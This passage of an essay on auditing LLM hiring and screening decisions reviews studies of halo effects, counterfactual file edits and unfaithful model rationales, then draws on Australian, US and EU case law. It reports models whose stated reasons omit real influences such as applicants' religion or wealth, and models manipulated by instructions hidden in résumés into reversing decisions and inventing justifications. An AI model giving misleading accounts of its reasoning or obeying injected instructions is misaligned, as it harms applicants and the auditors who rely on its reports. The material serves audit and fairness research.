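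The results from Cao and colleagues are consistent with such a leak. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the separate judgments overall, but on only 64% of those about factual accuracy and 66% of those about the correctness of the final answer. Chance agreement would be 50%. Agreement figures alone can't show whether the models chose different winners because they disagreed about accuracy, or whether each rated an answer as more accurate because it preferred that answer.

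Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for the halo effect more directly in the scores that 12 models gave student essays on several separate skills. Good essays tend to do well on every skill, and harsh judges give low scores throughout, so scores would rise and fall together even without a halo. Sunkavalli controlled for both and measured how much the scores still moved together. When a model gave all its scores in one response, the scores reflected a common impression. Asking for each score in a separate request reduced the effect by about half.

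Sunkavalli added the test of separate requests after registering the study's main plan, so it is more exploratory than the rest. A planned comparison at first suggested that the models' halo was at or above the level of trained human raters, but a check that used the same essays and scoring scales for both found no credible sign that the models' halo was worse. A halo of this size is therefore not a reason to prefer human scores, though even a halved effect could decide a close case.

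Criteria can also affect one another without any general impression. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model's verdict on one criterion can change when the same request includes other criteria or lists them in a different order. Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations against checklists of up to 10 items. When it received the whole list at once, about one verdict in nine differed from the one it gave on that item alone, and only 36% of the conversations kept all their verdicts. Chance variation can't explain this, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when a request was repeated. The paper's training method made smaller models more consistent on this task. It did not help Qwen3-32B here, but it did on two other tasks.

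The obvious precaution is to score each factor in a separate request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main procedure, citing evidence of halo effects in both people and models. In Sunkavalli's test, however, some of the effect remained even with separate requests, perhaps because a grader needs the whole essay to judge any one skill. A job application is easier to divide. The operator could send the reference letter in one request, without the applicant's name, and the work history in another, so the model that scores B's references never receives B's test result. An auditor could check for leaks by varying the test scores at random and seeing whether the scores for references change.

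Dividing the file doesn't make scores comparable between models or over time. In Sunkavalli's study, the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale when scoring the same essays. All five model version changes altered the average score, one of them by 133 points. If an operator registers a cut-off of 13 and its vendor then updates the model, the same applicant may no longer reach 13, even though the weights and cut-off are unchanged. The operator should also register the model version and the prompt, and rescore some old files after every update. In Sunkavalli's tests, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100.

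## Editing a file to test a named strength or weakness

Weights fitted to hundreds of decisions describe how a model usually decides, but R's complaint concerns only two decisions. An auditor can check a claim about one file more directly by changing the file and running the model again. If the defender says that B's test score of 6 made up for B's short experience, the auditor can lower the score to 4, the same as R's, change nothing else, and see whether the model still accepts B. The auditor can't test "B had other strengths" this way without knowing what to change.

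### What each edit should do

The three readings of R's rationale predict different results. If 4 years is below a strict minimum, no other improvement can help R, so the model should still reject R even with a test score of 6. On the but-for reading, enough extra years should lead to acceptance, and on the weakest reading they should only make acceptance more likely.

Testing the claim about B takes more than one edit. The system described earlier ignores experience and accepts anyone with a test score of 5 or more, so lowering B's score to 4 would make it reject B, just as the defender's account predicts. To detect that experience never counted, the auditor also has to add the missing years of experience to B's file. If the higher score had made up for those years, B should be able to get in with a 4 once they are added.

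| Version of B's file | System that weighs both factors | System that ignores experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, score of 6 (the original) | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1 year, score of 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 6 years, score of 4 | Accepts | Rejects |

The weighing system in the table uses the earlier weights of 1 and 2 and accepts totals of 13 or more. Only the last row distinguishes it from the system that ignores experience.

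An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret, because other factors may have been enough. Suppose a system adds up years, test marks and up to 5 points for references, and accepts totals of 10 or more. B has excellent references and a total of 12. Lowering the test score to 4 leaves B with 10 points, as does cutting the references to 3 points instead, so B still gets in either way. An auditor who tried each edit separately might conclude that neither strength mattered, but both edits together leave B with 8 points and a rejection. An unchanged verdict therefore counts against the claim that B would have failed without the high test score, but not against the weaker claim that the test score helped. The defender should say which claim it is making before the rerun. The auditor can also edit several named strengths together, or look at the total behind the verdict if the system produces one.

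A changed verdict can mislead too, because a model may react to an edit whatever its content. Deleting B's test score, for example, might make the application look incomplete, which is different from having an average score. The auditor therefore needs a control edit, a change of about the same size in the same place but unrelated to the claim. If adding a line about R's hobbies gets R accepted as often as adding three years of experience does, the result for the added years is not evidence that experience affected the verdict. Rerunning the unedited file shows how often the verdict changes without any edit.

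### Supplying the missing fact

Rastogi ran an experiment with all these controls, but the candidates were possible answers to factual questions, not job applicants. Six small models that anyone can download chose among four or six candidates, each described in a short encyclopedia profile. Rastogi then asked each model which candidate it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked.

One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose one of them, and its stated reason for ruling out another film, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile that gave the director's year of death as 2010, and Llama switched to *The Hole in the Wall*, citing the new sentence. The switch did not improve the answer, since the question was not about that film. The added sentence was false,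 as it came from another film's profile, but the test was only whether the missing fact affected the choice. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football, Llama kept its original choice.

Rastogi also added each sentence to a profile that the model had not mentioned. Each question therefore had four edited versions, with either the missing fact or the irrelevant sentence added to either the ruled-out profile or the unmentioned one. The table compares these versions in pairs. In each cell, the number before "to" shows how many times only the edit named first made the model pick the edited profile, and the number after it shows how many times only the other edit did. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for twelve comparisons.

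| Comparison | Three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, in the ruled-out profile | 25 to 7* | 10 to 6 | 32 to 15 |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, in the unmentioned profile | 17 to 6 | 13 to 4 | 22 to 5* |
| Missing fact, in the ruled-out profile against the unmentioned one | 34 to 18 | 15 to 18 | 51 to 25* |
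| Irrelevant sentence, in the ruled-out profile against the unmentioned one | 19 to 9 | 11 to 9 | 36 to 9* |

The 25 to 7 split in the top row is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered. The odds ratio is 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26), and it remained significant when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But the absolute effect was small. In nearly 350 of the roughly 380 usable questions, the two sentences led to the same result. Supplying the fact changed the choice in 18 more questions than the irrelevant sentence did, or about 5% of the total.

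Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect in the unmentioned profile. If a model's choice really depends on candidates having a date of death, for example, adding one should help any candidate that lacks it. With four options, the result was 17 to 6, which was not significant after the correction. With six options, the result was significant, but only because of one model, Mistral. None of the three runs showed a significant effect in both the mentioned and the unmentioned profile. Neither effect appeared in the second group of models, though Rastogi notes that this run may have been too small to detect them.

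The strongest result was unrelated to the stated reasons. With six options, the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice far more often when Rastogi put it in the ruled-out profile than in the unmentioned one. This is probably because models tend to name their second choice when asked what they ruled out, and a smaller change is enough to move a second choice into first place. Rastogi tested this explanation on a subset of questions where the two profiles were about equally likely to be chosen before the edit, but the subset was too small to give a conclusive answer. A separate measure, the probability the model gave to the edited option, moved in the opposite direction on this comparison, and Rastogi could not explain why. The two measures agreed every time on the direction of the missing fact's effect.

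If hiring models behave similarly, almost any edit could change the verdict on an applicant near the cut-off. R was one point short under the weights of 1 and 2. If an auditor added a year of experience to R's file and R was then accepted, the auditor would have learned little without also trying an irrelevant edit in the same file.

Rastogi also found that about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model had described as missing. Anyone with the file can find such an error without running the model. An operator could check every rationale this way before sending it, and would have no excuse for telling an applicant that a reference was missing when it was in the file.

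As Rastogi acknowledges, the experiment does not establish whether the stated reason caused the original choice. A model that gets a new fact and chooses again is making a second decision from different information. The new sentence may have drawn attention to the profile, or a model that had invented its first reason may have acted consistently with it by chance. The rerun is therefore better at exposing a reason that played no part in the choice than at proving that a reason was the real one. If the reason played no part, supplying what was missing should make no difference, however often the auditor does it.

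### Factors that the rationale leaves out

Editing the factors that a rationale names can show that one of them had no influence, but not that the rationale left out a factor that did. Anyone who uses the holistic defence already admits that something was left out. The auditor therefore has to edit facts that nobody mentioned to find out whether the omitted factor was legitimate, such as a good reference, or improper, such as a surname.

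In *Walk the Talk?*, the study that produced the example of the two nurses, Matton and colleagues look for both faults together. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and writes new versions of the question in which one concept has changed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The effect of concept $C$ on the answer to question $x$ is then

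$$\text{effect}(x, C) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D\big(P_j \,\|\, P\big)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the model's answers to the original question, and $P_j$ is the distribution for the $j$-th of $k$ edited versions. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose the model accepts B on 90% of runs. If lowering B's test score cuts that to 50%, the effect is about 0.51, and if it cuts it only to 85%, the effect is about 0.01. The measure doesn't show whether an edit made acceptance more or less likely, so a fact that counted against B could get the same number as one that helped. An auditor who wants to verify an offsetting strength must also check that removing it makes acceptance less likely.

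Matton and colleagues compared these effects with how often the model's explanations credited each concept, and used the correlation as a faithfulness score. On 30 questions that invite stereotypes about two people, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, the same models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. These are old models, and with so few questions the margins of error were too wide to rank them confidently.

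Claude's explanations for one medical question had both faults. The question was how to manage the long-term condition of a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answer more than any other concept, with an effect of 0.32, but the explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who tested only the cited factors would have found that the vital signs hardly mattered, but would have missed the influence of her mental state.

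The kind of edit can change the finding. Another question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale, one checking the oven and the other asking for help with measurements, and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 almost always declined to choose and explained that the situation was ambiguous. After Matton and colleagues removed the wealth information, both models often chose the man asking for help. That information had apparently made them more cautious, perhaps because of safety training, but their explanations did not acknowledge its effect. Swapping the two men's wealth instead tests whether the models treat a rich man and a poor one alike. In hiring, deleting B's surname and replacing it with another are also different tests.

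### When the named offset is real but irrelevant

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) applied paired edits to hiring, lending and university admissions. In one example, which is very close to B's case, Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and wrote that the applicant's debt relative to income was an insurmountable problem. It approved the other and wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt.

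The approval named an offsetting strength that was in the file. Deleting that strength would probably have led to a rejection, since an applicant with heavy debt and poor credit is likely to fail. But the rejected version of the file had the same strength, so it cannot explain why the verdicts differed. To show that a named strength explains why one applicant was approved and another rejected, the defender must point to one that the rejected applicant lacked.

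A single pair could differ by chance, especially since the researchers ran each version only once. They therefore repeated the edit across 2,500 loan applications and counted the pairs in which the verdict changed. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, but the version naming a minority religion was approved 3.7 percentage points more often overall, which chance is very unlikely to explain. Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses in which the verdict changed.

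The hiring test used 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. The influences that the models usually left out of their reasoning changed the rate of interview offers by 2.7 to 5.1 points. These changes favoured women, applicants with names associated with Black Americans and, in one model, applicants who spoke Spanish. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any such systematic influence and leave open whether it is unfair. Spanish may be a legitimate advantage in some jobs, in which case the fault is that the model didn't mention it.

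Influences of this size matter to an operator that screens thousands of people, but they are very hard to detect in one file. If a factor changes about 4 verdicts in 100, editing it in R's file will usually leave the rejection in place. R could use the test to challenge a specific explanation, but would learn little about a general bias.

### Making the decision match the rationale

To get complete rationales, Luo and colleagues instructed three recent models to cite exactly the factors that affected their answers to the same kind of stereotype-inviting questions. The correlation between effects and citations rose by between 0.007 and 0.041, too little to distinguish from no improvement.

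Their own method changes the decision instead of the explanation. After the model gives an answer with reasons, a second model identifies the facts the reasons did not credit and deletes them from the question. The first model then answers the shortened question without access to its earlier response, so the deleted facts cannot influence its new answer.

The method worked very well on questions to which the researchers had added a hint, such as a user's remark about liking one of the options. They chose questions in which the hint had changed the model's answer. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. A planted hint is easy to separate from the rest of a question, however. On the stereotype questions, where the relevant facts are more entangled, the gains were smaller and the margins of error overlapped:

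| Model | Ordinary prompt | After removing uncredited facts | Removal combined with sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

The combined method also has the model split each question into smaller ones and answer them separately. This helps with reasons that the model cites but doesn't use, which removal alone doesn't address. If a model cites experience without using it, the removal method keeps experience in the file, and the new rationale may cite it again without using it.

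The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, often cited different facts when it answered the same question again. A fact that was kept because the first explanation cited it could therefore go uncited in the second, so deleting uncited facts left about as many hidden influences as before.

For B, the method would turn the holistic defence into a practical rule. If the rationale credits only B's experience and test score, the model has to decide again from those two facts alone, without B's references or surname. If it then rejects B, something the rationale didn't name was probably helping B. But the rule would be harsh on rationales as short as R's. Keeping only R's 4 years of experience would discard R's test score and every other strength, leaving too little to judge R fairly. An operator using this method would first have to ask the model for a full list of the strengths and weaknesses it considered.

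### Checking the new reasons as well as the verdict

A rerun also produces a new rationale, which the auditor should compare with the old one and with the file. Roy and colleagues made such comparisons after trying to manipulate models with requests from users who had no authority to change the hiring rules or with instructions hidden in résumés. They looked for new conflicts between the model's justification and the evidence, the rules or its own decision.

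The improper request reversed the decision in 93 comparisons, and the justification had a new problem in all of them. In one example, a model changed its marking of the requirements from unmet to met for the same résumé. This is partly expected, since an honest account of the same qualifications would rarely support the opposite verdict. But it shows that a model can supply qualifications to suit a decision, so a named strength is weak evidence until someone has checked for it in the file.

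The decision stayed the same in the other 2,098 comparisons, and 8 of these also had new problems. An auditor who recorded only decisions would have missed all 8. The low rate is reassuring, but Roy and colleagues checked whether justifications agreed with the evidence and the rules, not whether they reported what had caused the decision.

### Unnatural edits, chance and access

An auditor often can't change one fact in a résumé and leave everything else alone. If the auditor adds six years to R's total but not to the job history, the file contradicts itself, and the contradiction may affect the model's output. If the auditor adds a job to account for the years, R also gains an employer, a title and new duties. Luo and colleagues warn that removing one concept may change what the remaining text means, and Matton and colleagues' method sometimes fails when concepts are linked.

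Automatic editing can also produce odd files. In the example from Arcuschin and colleagues, the loan application combined the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, which is possible but unusual. In Rastogi's experiment, the sentences that supplied the missing fact differed from the irrelevant ones in how naturally they read. Among the third of questions where the two were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Using several wordings helps show that a result doesn't depend on one awkward sentence. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, signalled gender through pronouns, first names and explicit labels.

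Chance is a larger problem in practice than it was for Rastogi, who set the models to always give their most likely output and got the original choice in all 1,264 reruns of unedited questions. An operator's system may instead sample its output at random. If it accepts R's unedited file on 30% of runs, a single rerun has a 30% chance of accepting R after an edit that makes no difference. An edit that raised the rate to 50% would matter to R, but an auditor would need about 90 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

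Software that reads the answers can introduce errors. In 17.1% of the responses where this could be checked, Rastogi's first program recorded the option a model had just rejected as the one it had chosen. Left uncorrected, the error would have produced six significant results instead of four. A plain yes or no is easier for software to read than a paragraph about several candidates, but an auditor should still compare a sample of the recorded verdicts with what the model wrote.

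R can run almost none of these tests alone. They require the model, the exact prompt and the file as the model received it. Testing the defence of B also requires B's file, which R has no right to expect. If the system ranks applicants against one another, a faithful rerun needs everyone else's files too. Even the operator may be unable to repeat the decision if its vendor has since replaced the model, unless the operator kept access to the old version.

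## Courts on unexplained weighing and substituted reasons

Courts dealt with unexplained weighing long before anyone could rerun a decision with one fact changed. Two bodies of case law reach nearly opposite results. Australian judges may sentence an offender without saying how much each factor counted. In the United States, a lawyer who removes someone from a jury must give a reason if the other side raises a suspicion of racial discrimination, and must then keep to that reason. Both bodies of law concern human decision-makers, and neither governs hiring, so applying either to a screening model is an argument by analogy.

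### A driver's sentence

The main authority for the Australian approach is the High Court of Australia's *Markarian v The Queen* (2005). Anthony Markarian, a heroin addict, drove for a dealer, Vincent Caccamo, for about five months in exchange for heroin. He pleaded guilty to taking part in the supply of 415 grams. The trial judge said he would have started at about three and a half years, took off a quarter for the guilty plea and imposed two and a half years. The prosecution appealed, and the Court of Criminal Appeal of New South Wales raised the sentence to eight years.

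Caccamo, who ran the business, had also received eight years. R would recognise this as an apparent inconsistency, but here the judges named the compensating factor, Caccamo's cooperation with the police. The judge who sentenced him had given that a lot of weight. Anyone who doubted the explanation could ask what help Caccamo had given.

Justice Hulme, who wrote the appeal court's judgment, complained that the trial judge had given no reason for starting at three and a half years instead of five, seven or ten. Sentences like this made him wonder whether judges had simply "plucked" their figures "out of the air". He set out his own reasoning in steps:

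| Step | Sentence so far |
|---|---|
| Start from the maximum for supplying less than 250 grams | 15 years |
| Take off a third, mainly for Markarian's lesser role | 10 years |
| Take off a quarter for the guilty plea | 7.5 years |
| Add 18 months to 2 years for further offences | 9 to 9.5 years |
| Sentence imposed | 8 years |

The steps do not lead to eight years. Hulme had also mentioned a limited reduction for Markarian's efforts at rehabilitation, but Justice McHugh of the High Court thought this was unlikely to explain the gap.

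All six High Court judges agreed to set the sentence aside and send the case back. The four who wrote the main judgment said that Hulme had wrongly started from the maximum for a less serious offence than Markarian's, on the assumption that supplying more than 250 grams must be worse than supplying less. They pointed out that someone might supply a small amount to addict an infant.

They endorsed a method that Australian courts call instinctive synthesis, in which the judge identifies all the relevant factors, weighs them together and arrives at a single sentence. They said that there is no single correct sentence, and that judges must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant but need not follow a particular path to the result. They objected to adding and subtracting years for each factor because the factors overlap. A guilty plea, remorse and help to the police may all come from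 the same change of heart, so a judge who gave separate credit for each could count it three times.

Judges must still name the factors they weigh, but they need not put a number on them. The High Court of Australia said that the law "strongly favours transparency", and accepted that some arithmetic may be useful in simple cases. An employer that followed the same rule could not defend B's acceptance by citing unnamed strengths. It would have to name B's test score, but it could give the test more weight in B's case and experience more weight in A's. An auditor therefore could not use the contradiction between A, B and R against this employer.

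An Australian appeal court can also set aside a sentence that is plainly unjust, even if it can't identify the mistake behind it. This power limits the effect of unexplained weighing much as a cap on the free term would. But it works best on outcomes that come in degrees, because a court can tell more easily that a sentence is several years too long than that an employer should have picked R over B.

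### Whether numbers reveal mistakes or cause them

McHugh agreed with the majority and defended instinctive synthesis at greater length. He thought Hulme's method only looked exact. Hulme had criticised the trial judge for an unexplained starting point, but his own reduction of a third was just as unexplained, and dividing the decision into stages gave him more such figures to get wrong. McHugh also cited psychological research showing that people combine evidence badly and tend to seize on one or two familiar or striking factors. He thought starting with only some of the facts made this worse.

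Hulme had also looked at official statistics, which showed that courts in the state sentenced 22 people for the same offence between July 1995 and December 2001 and gave none of them more than eight years. He noticed that his figure was high but kept it. McHugh suspected that the appeal court overlooked the comparison because it was confident in the calculation.

Justice Kirby drew the opposite lesson, that Hulme's error was visible only because he had written down his starting point. If Hulme had arrived at eight years by instinct, Kirby thought, the High Court would probably never have heard the appeal. McHugh replied that the staged method causes the errors it then exposes. But hiding a starting point doesn't make it more accurate. The trial judge and the appeal court were five and a half years apart on the same facts, and neither gave a good reason for its starting point. The case shows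 that written steps make mistakes easier to find, but one case can't settle which method produces fewer of them.

Kirby also saw that some judges will feel safer keeping their reasoning to themselves, because the more steps they explain, the more an appellant can attack. An operator has the same reason to say less if applicants can use its rationales against it.

Even McHugh expected judges to go beyond listing the factors and indicate in words how much they mattered, for instance by identifying the critical features of the case. R would learn more from "The test score was critical for B" than from "B had other strengths", though less than from a number.

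Pre-registered weights are value judgments too, but McHugh's complaint about false precision applies less to them. Hulme settled on a third after reading about Markarian, and nothing committed him to using the same fraction for the next driver. The majority's point about overlapping factors is harder to avoid, because an operator that registers separate weights for leadership, initiative and responsibility may credit one achievement three times.

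### Evidence on consistency

In *Barbaro v The Queen* (2014), the High Court confirmed instinctive synthesis and held that even stating the range within which a sentence should fall wrongly suggests that sentencing is mathematical. Anderson, Bagaric and Murphy (2023), in *Correcting the Manifest Error That Is the Approach to Manifest Error*, argue that this leaves appeal courts without a proper basis for their decisions. The most common ground of appeal against a sentence is that it is manifestly too harsh or too lenient. Courts often say that there is little to argue about here and that other cases are not much help. But nobody can say that a number is too large without another to compare it with, so Anderson and colleagues want appeal courts to use sentencing statistics and comparable cases.

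They also report that these appeals succeed fairly often, which suggests that trial judges quite often impose sentences that appeal judges consider well outside the acceptable range. The success rate doesn't measure how consistent sentencing is overall, because offenders and prosecutors choose which sentences to appeal. The High Court holds that judges should apply principles consistently but need not produce numerically equal results. Outsiders can't easily check whether judges are applying principles consistently if the judges don't say how much weight they gave each one.

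The number of factors makes it harder still. Anderson and colleagues cite two older counts of the factors relevant to sentencing, 229 and 292. Cover's formula, discussed earlier, implies that a rule with a separate weight for each of 292 factors could reproduce any pattern of prison and non-prison sentences for up to 293 offenders, if their cases were varied enough.

Tai (2021), in *Instinctive synthesis*, interviewed judges in the Australian state of Victoria. Many were willing to overlook problems of transparency and consistency to keep their broad discretion. But the vast majority found some structure useful, and they grouped factors under broad headings such as the seriousness of the offence and the circumstances of the offender. Tai found that this informal process resembled the sentencing guidelines in England and Wales, which many Australian judges strongly oppose. She thinks these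 judges often mistake guidance for a strict limit on their discretion. Her interviews concern how judges describe and defend their method, so they don't show whether two judges would give the same offender similar sentences. They do suggest that people who value holistic judgment may already use more structure than they admit, and could write some of it down.

### Holding a lawyer to the reason given

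American trial lawyers can use peremptory strikes to remove a limited number of potential jurors without explaining why. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court set out a procedure for deciding whether a prosecutor has used these strikes to exclude people because of their race. If the defendant raises enough suspicion, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge then decides whether the strike was discriminatory. The reason need not be plausible when the prosecutor offers it, and the defendant still has to prove discrimination.

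The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005) shows how a defendant can challenge such a reason. At Thomas Miller-El's murder trial in Dallas, which ended in a death sentence, prosecutors struck 10 of the 11 eligible Black jurors (91%) but only 12% of the others. The justices found, by six votes to three, that the strikes were discriminatory. They considered these figures remarkable but found comparisons between individual jurors more persuasive. They held that if the reason for striking a Black juror applies just as well to a similar juror of another race who was allowed to serve, that is evidence of discrimination.

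Gillman, Graber and Whittington's abridged edition of the opinions in *Miller-El v. Dretke* reproduces several of these comparisons. Prosecutors said they struck Billy Jean Fields, a Black man who strongly supported the death penalty, because he would not impose it on anyone who could be rehabilitated. Fields had actually said he could impose it on such a person. Prosecutors accepted Sandra Hearn, a white woman who said she believed in the death penalty "if a criminal cannot be rehabilitated" and goes on committing the same kind of crime. The majority also noted that lawyers who were really worried about Fields's views would have asked him more questions.

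R's original complaint has the same form. The Supreme Court treats such a comparison as evidence that a judge should consider with everything else, though not as conclusive by itself. This is more sensible than dismissing such comparisons outright, as the defender does. In Miller-El's case, there was much other evidence, including a history of excluding Black jurors in Dallas.

The Court also barred substituted reasons. A prosecutor said he had struck another Black man, Joe Warren, for suggesting that death was an easy way out, but several jurors the prosecution accepted had said similar things. A lower court then defended the strike by saying that Warren was ambivalent about the death penalty in general, a reason the prosecutor had not given. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defense. Prosecutors are responsible for the reasons they give, and judging those reasons does not mean "thinking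 up any rational basis" for a strike. If employers had to follow this rule, an operator that rejected R for "too little experience" could not defend the rejection by citing R's references after R found B.

### How similar the comparison has to be

The majority refused to require that a juror used for comparison be identical except for race, because people vary too much and a defendant would almost never find such a juror. Justice Thomas, in dissent, agreed that the match need not be exact, but said that it must cover every reason the prosecutor gave. The prosecutor had also cited the criminal conviction of Warren's brother, and Sandra Jenkins, whom the majority compared with Warren, had no relative with a conviction. Thomas thought it illogical to treat her as comparable when only one of the prosecutor's two reasons applied to her.

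This is the best argument for the holistic defence in these cases, because lawyers, like employers, respond to combinations of traits. Thomas's version is also narrower than the defence R faces, since it counts only stated reasons. But he went beyond stated reasons when he explained why prosecutors had accepted Hearn. Her father was an FBI agent and she admired the police, and Thomas wrote that this was "likely why" they wanted her. He may well be right, but he supplied this compensating factor himself, 19 years after the trial.

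He could do so because the procedure requires lawyers to give reasons only for striking jurors, not for keeping them. The same gap would exist in hiring if the operator had to stand by its reason for rejecting R but could explain later why it accepted B. A bar on substituted reasons would therefore have to cover both decisions.

The justices also disagreed about how to score jurors' answers. Before asking jurors about the death penalty, prosecutors read a graphic description of an execution to 53% of the Black jurors but only 6% of the white ones. The state said it used this description for people who had seemed ambivalent on their questionnaires. Thomas calculated that this explanation fit 23 of 27 jurors, while the majority's racial explanation fit only 18. But his count depended on which jurors were classified as ambivalent. One woman indicated that she did not believe in the death penalty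 but also that she had no qualms about imposing it. Thomas counted her as ambivalent, and the majority did not. Because of disputes like this, an operator should register its scoring instructions along with its weights.

Later courts have differed on how similar the compared jurors must be. In *People v. Hardy* (2018), the California Supreme Court said that they must be "materially similar" in the respects that matter to the prosecutor's stated reason. Under that wording, an unrelated difference between two jurors does not defeat the comparison.

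*Chamberlin v. Fisher* (2018) was less favourable to the defendant. A Mississippi jury had sentenced Lisa Jo Chamberlin to death after prosecutors struck two Black jurors, citing three questionnaire answers as their reasons. A federal trial judge found that a white juror they accepted had given the same three answers, and ordered a new trial. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision, holding that *Miller-El* does not require state courts to compare jurors, especially when the defendant has not asked them to. It also deferred to the Mississippi Supreme Court's finding that each Black juror struck had given some answer that distinguished them from the white jurors who were accepted.

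Chamberlin had found a juror who matched on every stated reason, and she still lost. That was partly because federal courts owe unusual deference to state courts when reviewing convictions, though the Fifth Circuit said it would have ruled against her even without that deference. The Mississippi finding is troubling more generally because any two people will differ somewhere on a questionnaire with dozens of questions. If a court accepts any such difference as an explanation, it is allowing the holistic defence again.

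Even when the comparison succeeds, it can take many years. Justice Breyer, concurring in *Miller-El*, counted 17 years of litigation and 23 judges, 16 of whom had found no violation. He pointed out that even the prosecutor who makes a strike may not know the real reason for it, and he suggested reconsidering whether lawyers should have peremptory strikes.

### When a list of reasons costs nothing

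The bar on substituted reasons constrains a lawyer, who usually has time to give only a few reasons, each of which can be refuted. A screening model can write 40 reasons for every rejection in seconds. Its operator would not need to substitute reasons later, because any it wanted would already be on the list.

The effect of a long list of reasons depends on which standard of comparison a court uses. Suppose that half of all accepted applicants have any given weakness, and that the weaknesses are unrelated to one another. Out of 1,000 accepted applicants, about 125 would share all the weaknesses of someone rejected for three, about one would share all those of someone rejected for ten, and almost certainly none would share all those of someone rejected for twenty. Under Thomas's standard, an operator could protect itself by having its model list more reasons. Under the majority's standard,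 each added reason is another claim that R can compare with the files of accepted applicants. But if R discredits three reasons out of 40, the operator will say that the other 37 were enough.

A complete list without weights would also come close to what Australian courts ask of a judge. But McHugh's case for trusting judges with the weighing also relied on the fact that they explain their sentences in public, know what other courts have imposed and expect an appeal court to check their work. A company's screening system may operate under none of these conditions.

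One solution is to require the operator to give only a few reasons, perhaps no more than three, and to state that R would have been accepted if those had been different. An auditor could test that statement by editing R's file. If the model samples its output at random and each version of the file needs roughly 90 runs, as in the earlier example, changing the three reasons together would take 90 runs, plus another 90 on the original file. Removing each of 40 weaknesses separately would take 3,600 runs, and most of the edits would probably leave the verdict unchanged because the other weaknesses remained. The limit would leave out minor factors, but R needs to know what would have changed the outcome more than R needs a full list.

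The operator would also have to save the rationale when the model makes the decision. If the operator asks for reasons after R complains, the model writes new text rather than recalling what it did. A prosecutor can at least testify about what he was thinking, and the other side can question him. The operator also should not be able to generate 20 rationales at the outset and submit only the most convincing one, so the record should include every version the model wrote, with the date and the file the model was given.

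R benefits when a model can write reasons with little effort. No court could expect a lawyer to write an account of every juror, but an operator can have its model record the main strengths and weaknesses of every applicant, including those it accepts. B's test score would then be on record as an offsetting strength before anyone complained, and an auditor could check whether the model had credited the same score in the files of people it rejected. The record might still misstate the model's actual reasons, but it would prevent the operator from replacing a reason that R had discredited. A court would still have to decide whether discrediting that reason was enough for R to win.

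## Making the operator prove its case

Suppose R sues, and after hearing the evidence the judge still can't tell whether B's test score made up for B's short experience. In most civil cases the burden of proof falls on the person who sues, so R would lose, even if the operator had never shown that B had any strength.

Moving the burden to the operator reverses that result but doesn't change how testable the rationale is, because "B had other strengths" rules out the same observations whether the operator has to prove it or R has to disprove it. The move helps indirectly, by changing the operator's incentives. An operator that will lose unless it identifies the strength has a good reason to name it, keep B's file and rerun the model. If R bears the burden, the operator often does best by disclosing as little as possible.

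Lawyers also distinguish between having to state a reason, which they call a burden of production, and having to prove it, which they call a burden of persuasion. An operator with only a burden of production could answer R with one sentence, and R would then have to show that it was false. Under a burden of persuasion, the operator would have to convince the court that it was true.

### An opaque pay system

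The best-known European example is *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss* (1989), usually called *Danfoss*. It was decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law when national courts ask it to. A Danish company added individual supplements to basic pay, based on mobility, training and length of service, among other things. A woman who earned less than a man doing the same work could not find out why. Her union could show only that men in her wage group earned more on average, a gap of 6.85% according to Dawson, in *Proving Discrimination*.

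The Court ruled that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women's average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. Otherwise, women would have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay, because an average was the only evidence they could get.

R also sees outcomes but not how the operator weighed the factors. However, *Danfoss* helps only people with evidence of discrimination, which in that case meant sex discrimination. It does not cover an employer that treats people inconsistently for some other reason, or for no reason. R would also need a pattern across many applicants, and B is only one applicant.

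The Court then considered whether the employer could justify the pay gap by "mobility", which might mean the quality of someone's work or their willingness to work varying hours in varying places. The Court thought it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse, so the employer could not use quality to explain why women systematically earned less. It could rely on such adaptability, or on training, if it showed that these were important for the employee's specific tasks. The Court thus rejected the vaguest explanation, which suggests that an operator may struggle if its only answer is that B was the better candidate.

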